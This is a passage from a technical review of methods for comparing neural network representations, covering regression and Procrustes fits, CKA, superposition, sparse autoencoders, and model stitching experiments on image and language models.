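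Optimised noise shows what is possible at a given score, and real networks may behave better. But the result seems to depend mainly on how variance is distributed, since random data with the same variances gave almost the same curves as the brain recordings. Cloos and colleagues also found no single threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to capture most of the task information in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

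### Deleting most of a representation

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a direct test on BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components one after another from the activations of its 768-neuron last layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and measured how far the reduced representation was from the full one. They counted a distance as detectable if it exceeded the average distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

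| Measure | Components deleted before the distance was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) | Rank correlation with loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 |

The last column comes from a larger test on ten copies of BERT, with up to 767 components deleted from each. Projection-weighted CCA averages the CCA correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. It was the most sensitive measure in this test, but it did badly when Ding and colleagues compared whole networks. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Procrustes was a reasonable compromise across the two tests.

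Ding and colleagues did not include regression, but we can work out its results from the weighted average above. R² equals the share of variance that remains when the reduced representation is used to predict the full one, but it is 1 when the full representation is used to predict the reduced one, however many components are missing.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the measures could detect differences in behaviour. They used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned in the same way from one pretrained model but with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on unusual sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. They measured each copy's distance from the most accurate one, using only activations on ordinary sentences. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for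 Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so the activations on ordinary inputs contained some information about behaviour on unusual ones. But when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two other tests.

Large changes in activations are not always the important ones either. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on three kinds of task. They found that the layers that changed most were largely not the ones with the components that drove performance.

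### Changes that the map absorbs

A fitted map removes any difference that one of its permitted transformations can undo, even if the difference affects behaviour. Suppose B is now a fine-tuned copy of A, and both have a variance of 0.1 along *u*. The only change is that the component along *u* has the opposite sign in B. Least squares fits perfectly by flipping the sign back, and so does orthogonal Procrustes, because the flip is a reflection.

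If fine-tuning did not change the later layers, they multiply this component by 20 in both models, so an input that raises the output score by 6.3 in A lowers it by 6.3 in B. If fine-tuning also changed that factor to -20, B computes the same function as A. B's activations at this layer are identical in the two cases, so comparing activations at this layer alone cannot show whether the model's behaviour reversed or only its coordinates changed.

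The table shows how other changes to *u* affect the fit when A has a total variance of 100 and predicts B. Each entry is the share of B's variance that the prediction accounts for. In the last column, A's activations are the prediction, with no map applied.

| What happens to *u* in B | Free linear map | Rotation or reflection | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its sign flips | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| It stretches tenfold | 1 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
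| It shrinks tenfold | 1 | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |
| An unrelated signal of equal variance replaces it | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

A free map can rescale each direction separately, so it absorbs both the stretch and the shrinkage. A rotation can absorb neither, but only the stretch has much effect on the score. Stretching *u* tenfold raises its variance from 0.1 to 10, whereas shrinking it removes most of a component that was already tiny. Comparing the activations without a map exposes the sign flip along *u*, where the score is −3 because every prediction misses by twice the size of the component. The overall score is still 0.996.

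Unlike a separately trained network, a fine-tuned copy starts with the same coordinates as the original, so it makes sense to compare the two directly before fitting a map. If a fitted map then matches them much better, the improvement measures how much of the difference the map has absorbed. That difference could be a harmless rotation or a change in behaviour, so it still needs an explanation.

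A linear map compensates less well for a change that occurs only on certain inputs. Suppose *u* changes sign on one input in 100, perhaps when a particular phrase appears, and its variance is the same on those inputs as on the rest. The best single map multiplies the component along *u* by 0.98, which gives an R² of 0.96 along *u* and 0.99996 overall. But 99% of the squared error falls on the affected inputs. One can therefore fit the map on ordinary inputs, freeze it, and measure the error separately on inputs where the behaviour might have changed.

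### Directions the fitting data do not cover

The data determine a map only along directions in which the predictor's activations vary. Truong and Phan (2026) examined this for orthogonal Procrustes in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*. They trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying only the random seed, until the activations for each digit were tightly clustered around a single point. The layer they compared had 512 neurons, but its activations occupied only 45 to 50 dimensions in the three networks where they measured this. The fit therefore left the rotation undetermined on more than 460 dimensions.

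To test whether this mattered, Truong and Phan kept the part of the rotation that the data determined and replaced the rest with random alternatives. The outputs on held-out digits did not change. When they fed one network's activations to another's aligned final layer, the outputs still had an error of about 13%, but this error came from the dimensions that the data covered.

The result is reassuring for inputs that resemble the fitting data, since the held-out digits produced almost no activity outside the covered dimensions. It is much less reassuring when researchers use the map to transfer a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If part of that vector lies outside the covered dimensions, a Procrustes map sends that part in an arbitrary direction, while ridge regression sends it to zero. Neither error would change the fit's R². A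 map fitted only on ordinary text carries this risk if the behaviour of interest uses directions that ordinary text rarely activates.

### Nearly unchanged activations, different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning without fitting a map between them. He fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. He ran held-out examples through the original and fine-tuned models and measured the cosine similarity between their activations for each token at an early, a middle and a late layer.

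The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary had about 262,000 features, and each activation had 1,152 numbers.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
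|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence reasoning | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The contrast is smaller than it looks, partly because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and the distance between them is 28% of their length. Chopra also did not subtract the mean activation before computing the cosine. If all activations share a large constant component, their cosine similarity is high even when the parts that vary from token to token differ considerably.

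The SAE figures also do not show that the fine-tuned model uses different concepts. The SAE learned its dictionary from the original model and Chopra kept it frozen, so he is right that any change in its output must reflect a change in the activations. But fine-tuning may have moved the activations to places that the old dictionary describes poorly. Each feature also switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can turn many features on or off. Adding random noise as large as the shift from fine-tuning to the original activations would show how much of the fall comes from this sensitivity.

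Chopra also analyzed the activation differences directly, without the SAE. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance of the change on the three tasks for which he discusses it. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. So at least in the early layer, fine-tuning changed the activations mostly along one direction, and an average over the whole activation would dilute that change. The study covers one small model and one family of SAEs. Researchers have built other tools to locate the changed directions.

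### Low fits between networks with the same features

A low R² can mean that two networks represent different things, but superposition can also cause it. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular. This works when most features are inactive on any given input, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

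Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved how this affects regression. Let the column vector *z* hold the strengths of all the features for one input. Suppose the first network's activation is *Sz* and the second's is *Tz*, where the matrices *S* and *T* have fewer rows than columns. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, then with enough inputs the best linear map from the first network to the second, and its R², are

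$$W = TS^{\top}(SS^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert T - WS\rVert_F^2}{\lVert T\rVert_F^2}.$$

Neither formula still contains the features *z*, so R² depends only on how each network maps the features to its neurons. Even if two networks have identical features, a linear regression from the first to the second will fit imperfectly unless the first network's neurons preserve every combination of features that the second network's neurons use.

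For example, two networks with two neurons each might represent three independent, rarely active features of equal variance. The strengths of the three features are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Two neurons can preserve only two dimensions, so each network flattens the space along one direction. The first network flattens it along (1, 1, 1) and the second along (1, 1, −1).

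The two planes meet in a line along (1, −1, 0). Both networks preserve this direction, so R² along it is 1. The angle between the second network's other direction and the first network's plane has cosine 1/3, so R² along that direction is 1/9. Both directions have the same variance, so the overall R² is the average of the two, (1 + 1/9)/2, which is about 0.56, the same as linear CKA.

Despite this score, both networks still represent all three features, provided only one is active at a time. In the first network, the three features produce activations in directions 120 degrees apart. In the second, feature 3 lies halfway between features 1 and 2, at 60 degrees from each. In both networks, the direction of an activation identifies the active feature, and its length gives that feature's strength. Recovering three feature values from a two-dimensional activation in this way requires a nonlinear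 step, so linear regression cannot do it. Even nonlinear recovery fails if features are active together too often. For example, when features 1 and 2 are active at equal strength, the second network's activation is exactly the one that feature 3 would produce alone.

Larger networks can have much lower scores. If two networks pack 1,000 such features into 100 neurons each, using unrelated random matrices, the expected R² is only about 0.1. The features can still be recoverable, because according to compressed sensing theory, if at most *k* of *n* features are active at once, a random projection needs only on the order of *k* ln(*n*/*k*) neurons to preserve them. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found pairs of networks that shared only some of their features but had higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the second kind of pair compressed its features more heavily.

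### Do sparse features restore the fit?

If superposition causes a low regression score, recovering the features first should raise the score. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, using pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seed, but arranged their shared features differently across their neurons. Regression scores rose when Longon and colleagues predicted one network's neurons from the other's SAE features instead of its raw activations. They found similar increases between image networks trained on ImageNet, and between image networks and human brain recordings.

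Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they knew the true features. The R² from raw activations fell as compression increased, while features recovered by an SAE predicted the other network's activations much better. They then compared DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, with CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's SAE features predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

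The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from simulations. The SAEs for each pair had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, and they apply a nonlinear step, so they give the regression more flexible inputs. Liu and colleagues also trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. For both reasons, prediction would probably improve somewhat even without superposition. The theorem also has limits, because real features often occur together and have unequal variances, and networks with similar training may pack their features in similar ways.

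A low raw R² can mean either that two networks have different features or that they arrange the same features differently. Recovering the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help distinguish these cases, although SAEs trained on identical data sometimes learn different dictionaries. If one network keeps two features separable and another merges them so that they can't be recovered separately, the low score reflects a real difference.

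### Is the best-fitting model the right one?

Researchers often use regression to choose between networks, particularly in neuroscience, where they treat the artificial network that best predicts brain activity as a possible model of how the brain works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning by using known networks in place of the brain. They recorded 3,000 neurons per layer from a target network and tried to predict their activity from six candidate networks, one with the same architecture as the target. The candidates included convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back into earlier steps.

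With cross-validated ridge regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers. But for several layers in three of the target networks, another architecture scored higher. For example, CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who saw only the scores would have wrongly inferred that the network had recurrent connections. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, though some incorrect ones came close.

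Han and colleagues then made the test more realistic by removing the target's exact architecture from the candidates and asking only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. In many layers, the two families' scores overlapped heavily on both measures. In another comparison, AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different seed. A score that high does not mean that the brain and AlexNet are the same kind of network.

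*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports a similar test with realistic noise, using human judgments instead of neural activity. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear map from each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these judgments. They then used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial answers, as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the model that generated the answers should predict them best.

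The model that generated the artificial answers ranked first less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million answers. With about 100,000, closer to the size of a typical experiment, it ranked first less than half the time, although guessing would succeed only 5% of the time. These failures occurred on held-out images, so cross-validation did not prevent them. Reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not help, so differences in the number of neurons were not the main cause. Errors were more common when the map had to change a model's geometry substantially to match human judgments. One version of CLIP ranked first especially often when other models had generated the answers.

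Avitan and Golan also found that maps with more freedom predicted human judgments better but made it harder to identify which model had generated the artificial answers. The exact percentages depend on the 20 models and the task, and the study did not test neural recordings. Still, the trade-off is a reason to report results from a restricted map alongside those from a free one, even when the free map predicts better.

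## Building a stitched model

Model stitching runs one network's later layers on another network's activations, so unlike regression scores and CKA, it takes into account what later layers do with activations. The network that supplies the early layers is called the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is called the receiver. Both are frozen. A small trained map between them, called the stitching layer, converts the sender's activations into a form the receiver can use.

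### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the stitched convolutional neural networks "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has five convolutional layers and misclassifies 43% of ImageNet's validation images. They used three senders with almost the same architecture. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, and one on both.

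They cut AlexNet after each convolutional layer in turn and replaced everything before the cut with the sender's layers. They then trained the stitching layer on ImageNet's labelled images to make the combined network classify as accurately as possible. The table gives the share of validation images that the combined network misclassified.

| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
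|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the sender's training data, while the fifth layer of the Places network worked poorly in place of AlexNet's own. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images generically and later layers are more specific to a task. But the 65% could be explained either by the Places network discarding information needed to recognize ImageNet's classes, or by it keeping that information in a form the stitching layer could not convert.

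Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) extended the experiments to different architectures in a longer paper of the same title. When AlexNet's later layers received activations from VGG16, a deeper and more accurate classifier, the error fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Feeding AlexNet's activations into VGG16's later layers almost always made VGG16 worse. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore say that one representation "covers" another if a map can produce the second from the first, and call the two equivalent only if each covers the other.

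Some combinations failed. With VGG16 as the sender and ResNet-50 as the receiver, the error stayed above 90% at every cut. VGG16 misclassifies only 28.5% of images on its own, so its layers preserve enough information, and the problem must lie in converting it for ResNet-50. Lenc and Vedaldi suspect that the activations are incompatible because VGG16 lacks residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

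### The stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues defined the method formally. Let *r* be the sender's early layers and *f*<sub>>ℓ</sub> the receiver's layers after layer ℓ. Let 𝒮 be the family of maps that the stitching layer may use, and 𝓛 the loss on the task, for example the share of images misclassified. The stitched loss is the lowest that any map in the family can reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r; f) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r\big).$$

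The stitching penalty is this loss minus the loss of the intact receiver, 𝓛(*f*). For the Places sender cut after layer 5, the penalty is 65 − 43 = 22 percentage points. For VGG16 stitched into AlexNet, it is 34.9 − 42.5 = −7.6 points.

Bansal and colleagues write that the sender's layers are at least as good as the receiver's if the penalty is "non-negative". They must have meant zero or below, because a lower penalty means a lower loss by their definition, and elsewhere they treat a negative penalty as an improvement.

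Since it is impossible to try every map in 𝒮, researchers train a single map by gradient descent on the task's training data and measure the penalty on test data. Apart from sampling error, this measurement is an upper bound on the penalty in the definition. A low measured penalty shows that a good map exists, but a high one may only mean that training did not find one.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved how the stitched loss relates to regression when the loss is a squared error and the stitching layer is linear. After taking square roots, their bound is

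$$\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{stitched}}} \le \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{receiver}}} + \kappa\sqrt{E}.$$

Here *E* is the squared error of the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's, and κ is the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference between two activations. The proof uses this regression map as the stitching layer. The later layers magnify its errors by at most κ, and the best stitching layer does at least as well.

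The bound shows how regression and stitching can disagree. In the earlier example, one network lacked a direction *u* with a variance of 0.1, which a later layer multiplied by 20. R² was 0.999, but κ√*E* is 20 × √0.1, or about 6.3, so the bound allows a large penalty. If the task depends on *u*, the stitched model will perform worse. A sender can also have a low penalty and a poor R² if the later layers ignore whatever the regression missed. If the networks differ only in the sign of *u*, stitching misses the difference, as regression does, because the stitching layer can flip the sign back.

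### Where to cut

Lenc and Vedaldi usually cut just before a ReLU. In related experiments, they had trained linear maps to compensate for flipped or rotated images, and found the maps harder to learn after a ReLU because all activations there are non-negative. A linear map can output negative numbers, which the receiver would never get from its own ReLU. But when they later compared cuts before and after ReLUs in AlexNet and VGG16, the position made little or no difference.

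In residual networks and transformers, residual connections also carry information around blocks. A cut inside a block would have to account for this second route, so cutting between blocks is simpler. In a transformer, the stitching layer then maps one network's residual stream to the other's. Bansal and colleagues cut only between blocks, though they expect similar results from cuts inside them.

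A cut just before the output does not really test the receiver. Insulla and colleagues proved that if only a linear layer follows the cut, the stitched model does exactly as well as the best linear readout of the sender's activations. If the receiver's output layer is a matrix *W* and the stitching layer is a matrix *S*, the stitched model applies *WS* to the sender's activation. When the rows of *W* are linearly independent, *WS* can equal any matrix of the right shape, so the receiver's weights don't affect the best achievable result and the test becomes a linear probe. This affects the last cut in a typical ResNet, where only an average over positions and a linear layer remain. It does not directly apply to a language model, whose output matrix has many more rows than columns, so the rows cannot be independent.

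When two networks have different architectures, it isn't obvious which layers to join. Lenc and Vedaldi tried many pairs and found that spatial resolution, the size of the grid of positions in a layer, predicted success better than depth. They also joined different layers of a single network. Skipping layers could reduce accuracy substantially, but feeding a later layer's activations back into an earlier one, so that they passed through some layers twice, tended to preserve it. A low penalty therefore does not show that the two layers do the same job.

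### Choosing the family of maps

The family 𝒮 determines which differences between the networks do not affect the penalty. Suppose we rotate all the sender's activations. If 𝒮 contains every rotation, it also contains a map that undoes the rotation and then applies the previous best map, so the lowest possible loss stays the same. The same argument works for permutations if 𝒮 contains all permutations, and for invertible linear maps if it contains all linear maps.

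For convolutional networks, the stitching layer is usually a 1×1 convolution. At each position in the image, it replaces the incoming channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's filters, with weighted sums of those channels. The weights are the same at every position, and the layer cannot move information from one position to another. If both networks have 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid at the stitching point, the 1×1 convolution needs 4,096 weights. An unrestricted linear map would need about 4.3 billion, because it would connect each of the 65,536 numbers on one side to each of the 65,536 on the other.

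For transformers, Bansal and colleagues apply the same matrix to each token. In their vision transformer, this matrix has 768 × 768 weights. In both cases, every layer of the stitched model except the stitching layer comes unchanged from one of the two networks.

They surround the convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance. This makes the layer easier to train, and it adds little power because the normalisation is just a fixed scaling and shift of each channel after training. Like Lenc and Vedaldi, they train the layer on the task itself, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Klabunde and colleagues note that the alternative, fitting the layer to the receiver's own activations, is an ordinary least-squares problem when the layer is a linear map.

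The stitching layer has to be weak because a powerful one could learn the task itself. If it contained a whole image classifier, the stitched model would succeed even if the sender only passed on raw pixels. How weak the layer must be is partly an empirical question. Bansal and colleagues tried convolutions from 1×1 to 9×9 between two small ResNets with different random seeds, and the test error hardly changed, although the larger convolutions can combine information from neighbouring positions.

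The type of stitching layer mattered more in Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* stitched together two 24-layer vision transformers: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2, a linear stitching layer reached 26.1% accuracy at classifying satellite images, and a small two-layer network reached 51.7%. With a cut after layer 22, the accuracies were much closer, at 69.6% and 71.8%.

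Mai and colleagues also tried a more expressive stitching layer, a trainable copy of one of the sender's transformer layers, which can move information between tokens. It did worse than the two-layer network in most cases, so a more expressive layer does not necessarily learn a better map. The two-layer network is a reasonable choice for building an accurate combined model. But its success is weaker evidence that two representations are similar than a linear map's success would be, because it can also make nonlinear changes.

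### Stitching a network to itself

Training an extra layer can itself change the result, so a penalty of zero is not always the right baseline. Researchers can measure this effect by using the same network as both sender and receiver, since the ideal stitching layer would then change nothing. When Lenc and Vedaldi did this with a layer trained from random weights, the network did modestly worse than before, so imperfect training probably causes part of the penalty in their other experiments.

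The bias can also go the other way, particularly when the networks have not previously learned the task. A linear probe on the intact SigLIP 2 classified 53.5% of the satellite images correctly. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 22, the stitched model reached 71.8%, an apparent gain of 18.3 points. But SigLIP 2 stitched to itself at the same place reached 68.9%, so 15.4 of those points could come from training the stitching layer on satellite images, without DINOv2. The remaining 2.9 points are a fairer estimate of what DINOv2 contributed.

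### Stitching an untrained network

Bansal and colleagues used a different control to check that the stitching layer was not learning the task. They replaced the sender with a network that still had its random starting weights. If the stitched model had still performed well, its success with trained senders would have been little evidence about their representations. The penalty was high, especially for later cuts. Insulla and colleagues also suggest using this control to measure how much unwanted learning the stitching layer does.

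For early cuts, however, even the untrained sender had a low penalty. Bansal and colleagues infer that a trained network's early layers behave much like random ones, and CKA showed the same pattern. Random filters can preserve most of the information in an image, and after an early cut the receiver still has many trained layers to process it. So a low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence that two trained networks have learned the same thing there. The gap between the trained and untrained senders at the same cut is more informative than the penalty alone.

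### Why not use a simpler or stronger join?

The simplest alternative is to connect the two networks without a map. When Lenc and Vedaldi did this, the error exceeded 99%, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This test can fail even when the networks compute the same function. In the earlier two-neuron example, swapping the neurons and their weights left the output at 13. If the receiver gets the swapped activation (1, 5) but keeps its original weights, it computes 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7.

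Fine-tuning all the receiver's later layers is too flexible, and a linear probe underestimates the information in early layers. Stitching avoids both problems by keeping the receiver's later layers but freezing them. They provide the nonlinear processing that an early layer's information needs, but they cannot adapt to their input.

### The case for stitching over CKA

Bansal and colleagues give four reasons to prefer stitching to CKA. The first is that a stitching layer can ignore added noise without hurting performance, whereas the noise lowers CKA. Their example adds 1,000 noise coordinates to a representation. If the original has 512 uncorrelated coordinates and all 1,512 have equal variance, CKA between the original and extended versions is √(512/1,512), or about 0.58.

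The size of this effect depends on the noise's variance. If the noise had a tenth of the variance, CKA would still be 0.99. Linear regression also works well on this example in one direction, because the extended representation predicts the original perfectly.

Their second argument is that CKA is symmetric, so it could not show results like those for VGG16 and AlexNet. Bansal and colleagues found a similar contrast between networks trained on different amounts of data. CKA could be as low as 0 even though the better network's layers improved the other network.

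Stitching also gives a result in meaningful units. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers loses at most 3 points of accuracy, whereas it is hard to say what the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 means. The penalty still applies only to one task, one cut and one family of maps.

Their last argument is about invariance. A 1×1 convolution cannot undo a shuffle of the pixels, so stitching should detect damage that CKA ignores. This objection to CKA applies when each row of the activation matrix covers a whole image. If each row covers one position, shuffling pairs up the wrong rows and CKA falls too. Stitching still lets researchers choose the invariance directly by changing 𝒮.

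Ignoring useless features also has a drawback, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, because the task determines which features are useless. If the task is only to tell animals from vehicles, a sender that cannot distinguish cats from dogs may have no penalty. Insulla and colleagues describe kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, as a stronger notion of similarity than stitching, because representations that are similar in that sense can also be stitched, but the reverse need not hold. Under their bound, this guarantee becomes weak when the later layers magnify small differences.

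### What stitching costs

Stitching takes more computation than CKA or regression. Each cut needs a separate training run in each direction, and every training step passes through the receiver's later layers. Klabunde and colleagues say that this training can make the results unstable. When Lenc and Vedaldi repeated their runs with new random starting weights, the results varied little for compatible layers and more for incompatible ones, so runs that give a high penalty most need repeating.

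Bansal and colleagues also concede that different architectures require a careful choice of 𝒮. For example, if two layers have grids of different sizes, one must be resized before a 1×1 convolution can connect them. Lenc and Vedaldi resized by interpolation and caution that resizing can affect the score. But it cannot explain all the differences they saw, since layer pairs that needed the same reduction in size had errors ranging from 59.2% to 95.4%.

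## What stitching found about separately trained image networks

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test two opposing views of what training produces. In the "snowflakes" view, every well-trained network learns different internal representations, and one network's layers are useless to another even if the two differ only in their random starting weights. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, in which all happy families are alike.

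If the second picture is right, good networks should be able to exchange early layers with little loss of accuracy, even when they were trained in different ways. Early layers from a better network should also improve a weaker one, because they would be a better version of the layers they replace. Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions in 2021, mostly on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

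### Different random seeds

Researchers trained two networks from different random seeds for each of several architectures: a ResNet-18, versions of it with half and twice the width, a much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. They then stitched each pair together at a series of layers, which added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. Pairs trained on entirely separate sets of images gave similar results, so memorising the same examples could not alone explain the networks' compatibility. CKA was inconsistent for networks that differed only in their seed, and it could fall to 0.

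These low penalties are compatible with the very small neuron matches that Wang and colleagues found, because a stitching layer only has to supply what the receiver's later layers use, not reproduce every neuron.

Most of the evidence comes from the middle and late cuts, because even an untrained sender has a low penalty at the first few layers. CIFAR-10 is also an easier test than ImageNet. On ImageNet, the penalty between Lenc and Vedaldi's two AlexNets reached 7 points after the fifth layer, although AlexNet is an older architecture.

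### Stitching connectivity

Bansal and colleagues turned this result into a general property of pairs of networks. Let *A* and *B* be two trained networks with the same architecture and *L* layers. For each *i* from 0 to *L*, replace the first *i* layers of *A* with those of *B* and train a stitching layer *s*ᵢ at the join:

$$S_i = A_{>i} \circ s_i \circ B_{\le i}.$$

*S*₀ is *A*, and *S*<sub>L</sub> is *B*. Along the sequence, *B*'s layers replace *A*'s one at a time. The two networks are stitching-connected if every network in the sequence has a test loss comparable to *A*'s.

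"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" conjectures that almost any two networks are stitching-connected if both were trained by the same stochastic gradient descent procedure, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples, with independent seeds and independent samples from the same source of data. The conjecture is informal because it covers only "natural" architectures and data, and the paper does not define "natural". It would be surprising if true, because a large network can fit its training images perfectly with an enormous number of different weight settings, including some that just memorise the images. If the conjecture holds, gradient descent nearly always finds settings whose internal representations are compatible.

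Mode connectivity is an older finding that also concerns the solutions gradient descent reaches. If we treat all of a network's weights as the coordinates of a point, a path of low test loss often connects the points for two trained networks. The path is usually curved, though it can be straight if the two networks share their starting weights and the first part of their training. The networks along the path have different weights from both endpoints, so we can't tell from the path whether the endpoints' layers are interchangeable. A stitching sequence has only as many steps as the network has layers, and each step is easy to interpret because it swaps in one more of *B*'s layers.

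Bansal and colleagues add that all the networks in the sequence have the same architecture, because one can merge the stitching layer into a neighbouring layer. This works in a plain convolutional network, where a 1×1 convolution followed by another convolution is equivalent to a single convolution. It is less exact in a ResNet, where a residual connection often carries the stitching layer's output around the next block without passing it through any weights that could absorb the layer.

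### Training without labels, or with poor ones

Networks can also learn from images without labels, through self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of one photograph. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with these methods, each with a linear classifier added afterwards, and stitched their early layers to the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. The stitched models had at most about 5 percentage points of additional error at any layer. Most of the networks were about 75% accurate on their own, but the SimCLR network reached only 68.8%, so its lower accuracy probably explains part of any additional error from stitching at its last layers.

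Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and a ResNet-18. Stitching worked in both directions, with a penalty of at most 3 points, in the same range as for two supervised networks with different seeds. CKA between the same two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and indicated a larger difference than between two supervised networks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the representations differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. This is a reasonable interpretation of the low penalty, but only for this task.

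In another experiment, the senders still trained on CIFAR-10 images, but with less informative labels. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects such as ships and trucks. Three others learned from labels that were 10%, 50% and 100% random, respectively. The receiver was a normal CIFAR-10 classifier.

The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except in the network whose labels were all random. Early layers therefore seem to learn features that the network's labels do not require. For example, a network trained to tell animals from objects does not need to distinguish a cat from a dog, yet its first half preserved enough information for the receiver to do so. The half-random labels were also less harmful than they sound, because about 55% of the images still had the right label (a random label is correct one time in ten).

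The training labels did affect the result in the later layers, so Bansal and colleagues limit their conclusion that "all roads lead to Rome" to the early layers.

### Better networks as senders

To test the second prediction, they varied how much data, training time or width a ResNet-18 had on CIFAR-10.

| What varied | Senders | Receiver | Effect of a better sender | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 | 10,000 images | Lower error | As low as 0 between 5,000 and 25,000 images |
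| Training time | 40, 80 and 160 epochs | 80 epochs | Lower error | High between 80 and 160 epochs |
| Width | 0.25, 1 and 2 times normal | A narrower network | Lower error, but not in reverse | 0.7 to 0.9 between 0.25 and 2 times |

At the last cuts, nearly all of the stitched model comes from the better network, so an improvement is unsurprising. But the receiver's remaining layers still had to use activations from a network they had not trained with, and Bansal and colleagues point out that this could easily have failed. A network trained on few images might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, while a network trained on many images might have relied on complex features, such as a furry ear, that the weaker network's later layers could not use.

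Some of the improvement could come from training the stitching layer, as it did when SigLIP 2 was the receiver. The sender trained on 10,000 images controls for this, because the receiver was trained on the same number. The difference between the 25,000-image sender and the 10,000-image one is therefore the fair measure of what the extra data contributed.

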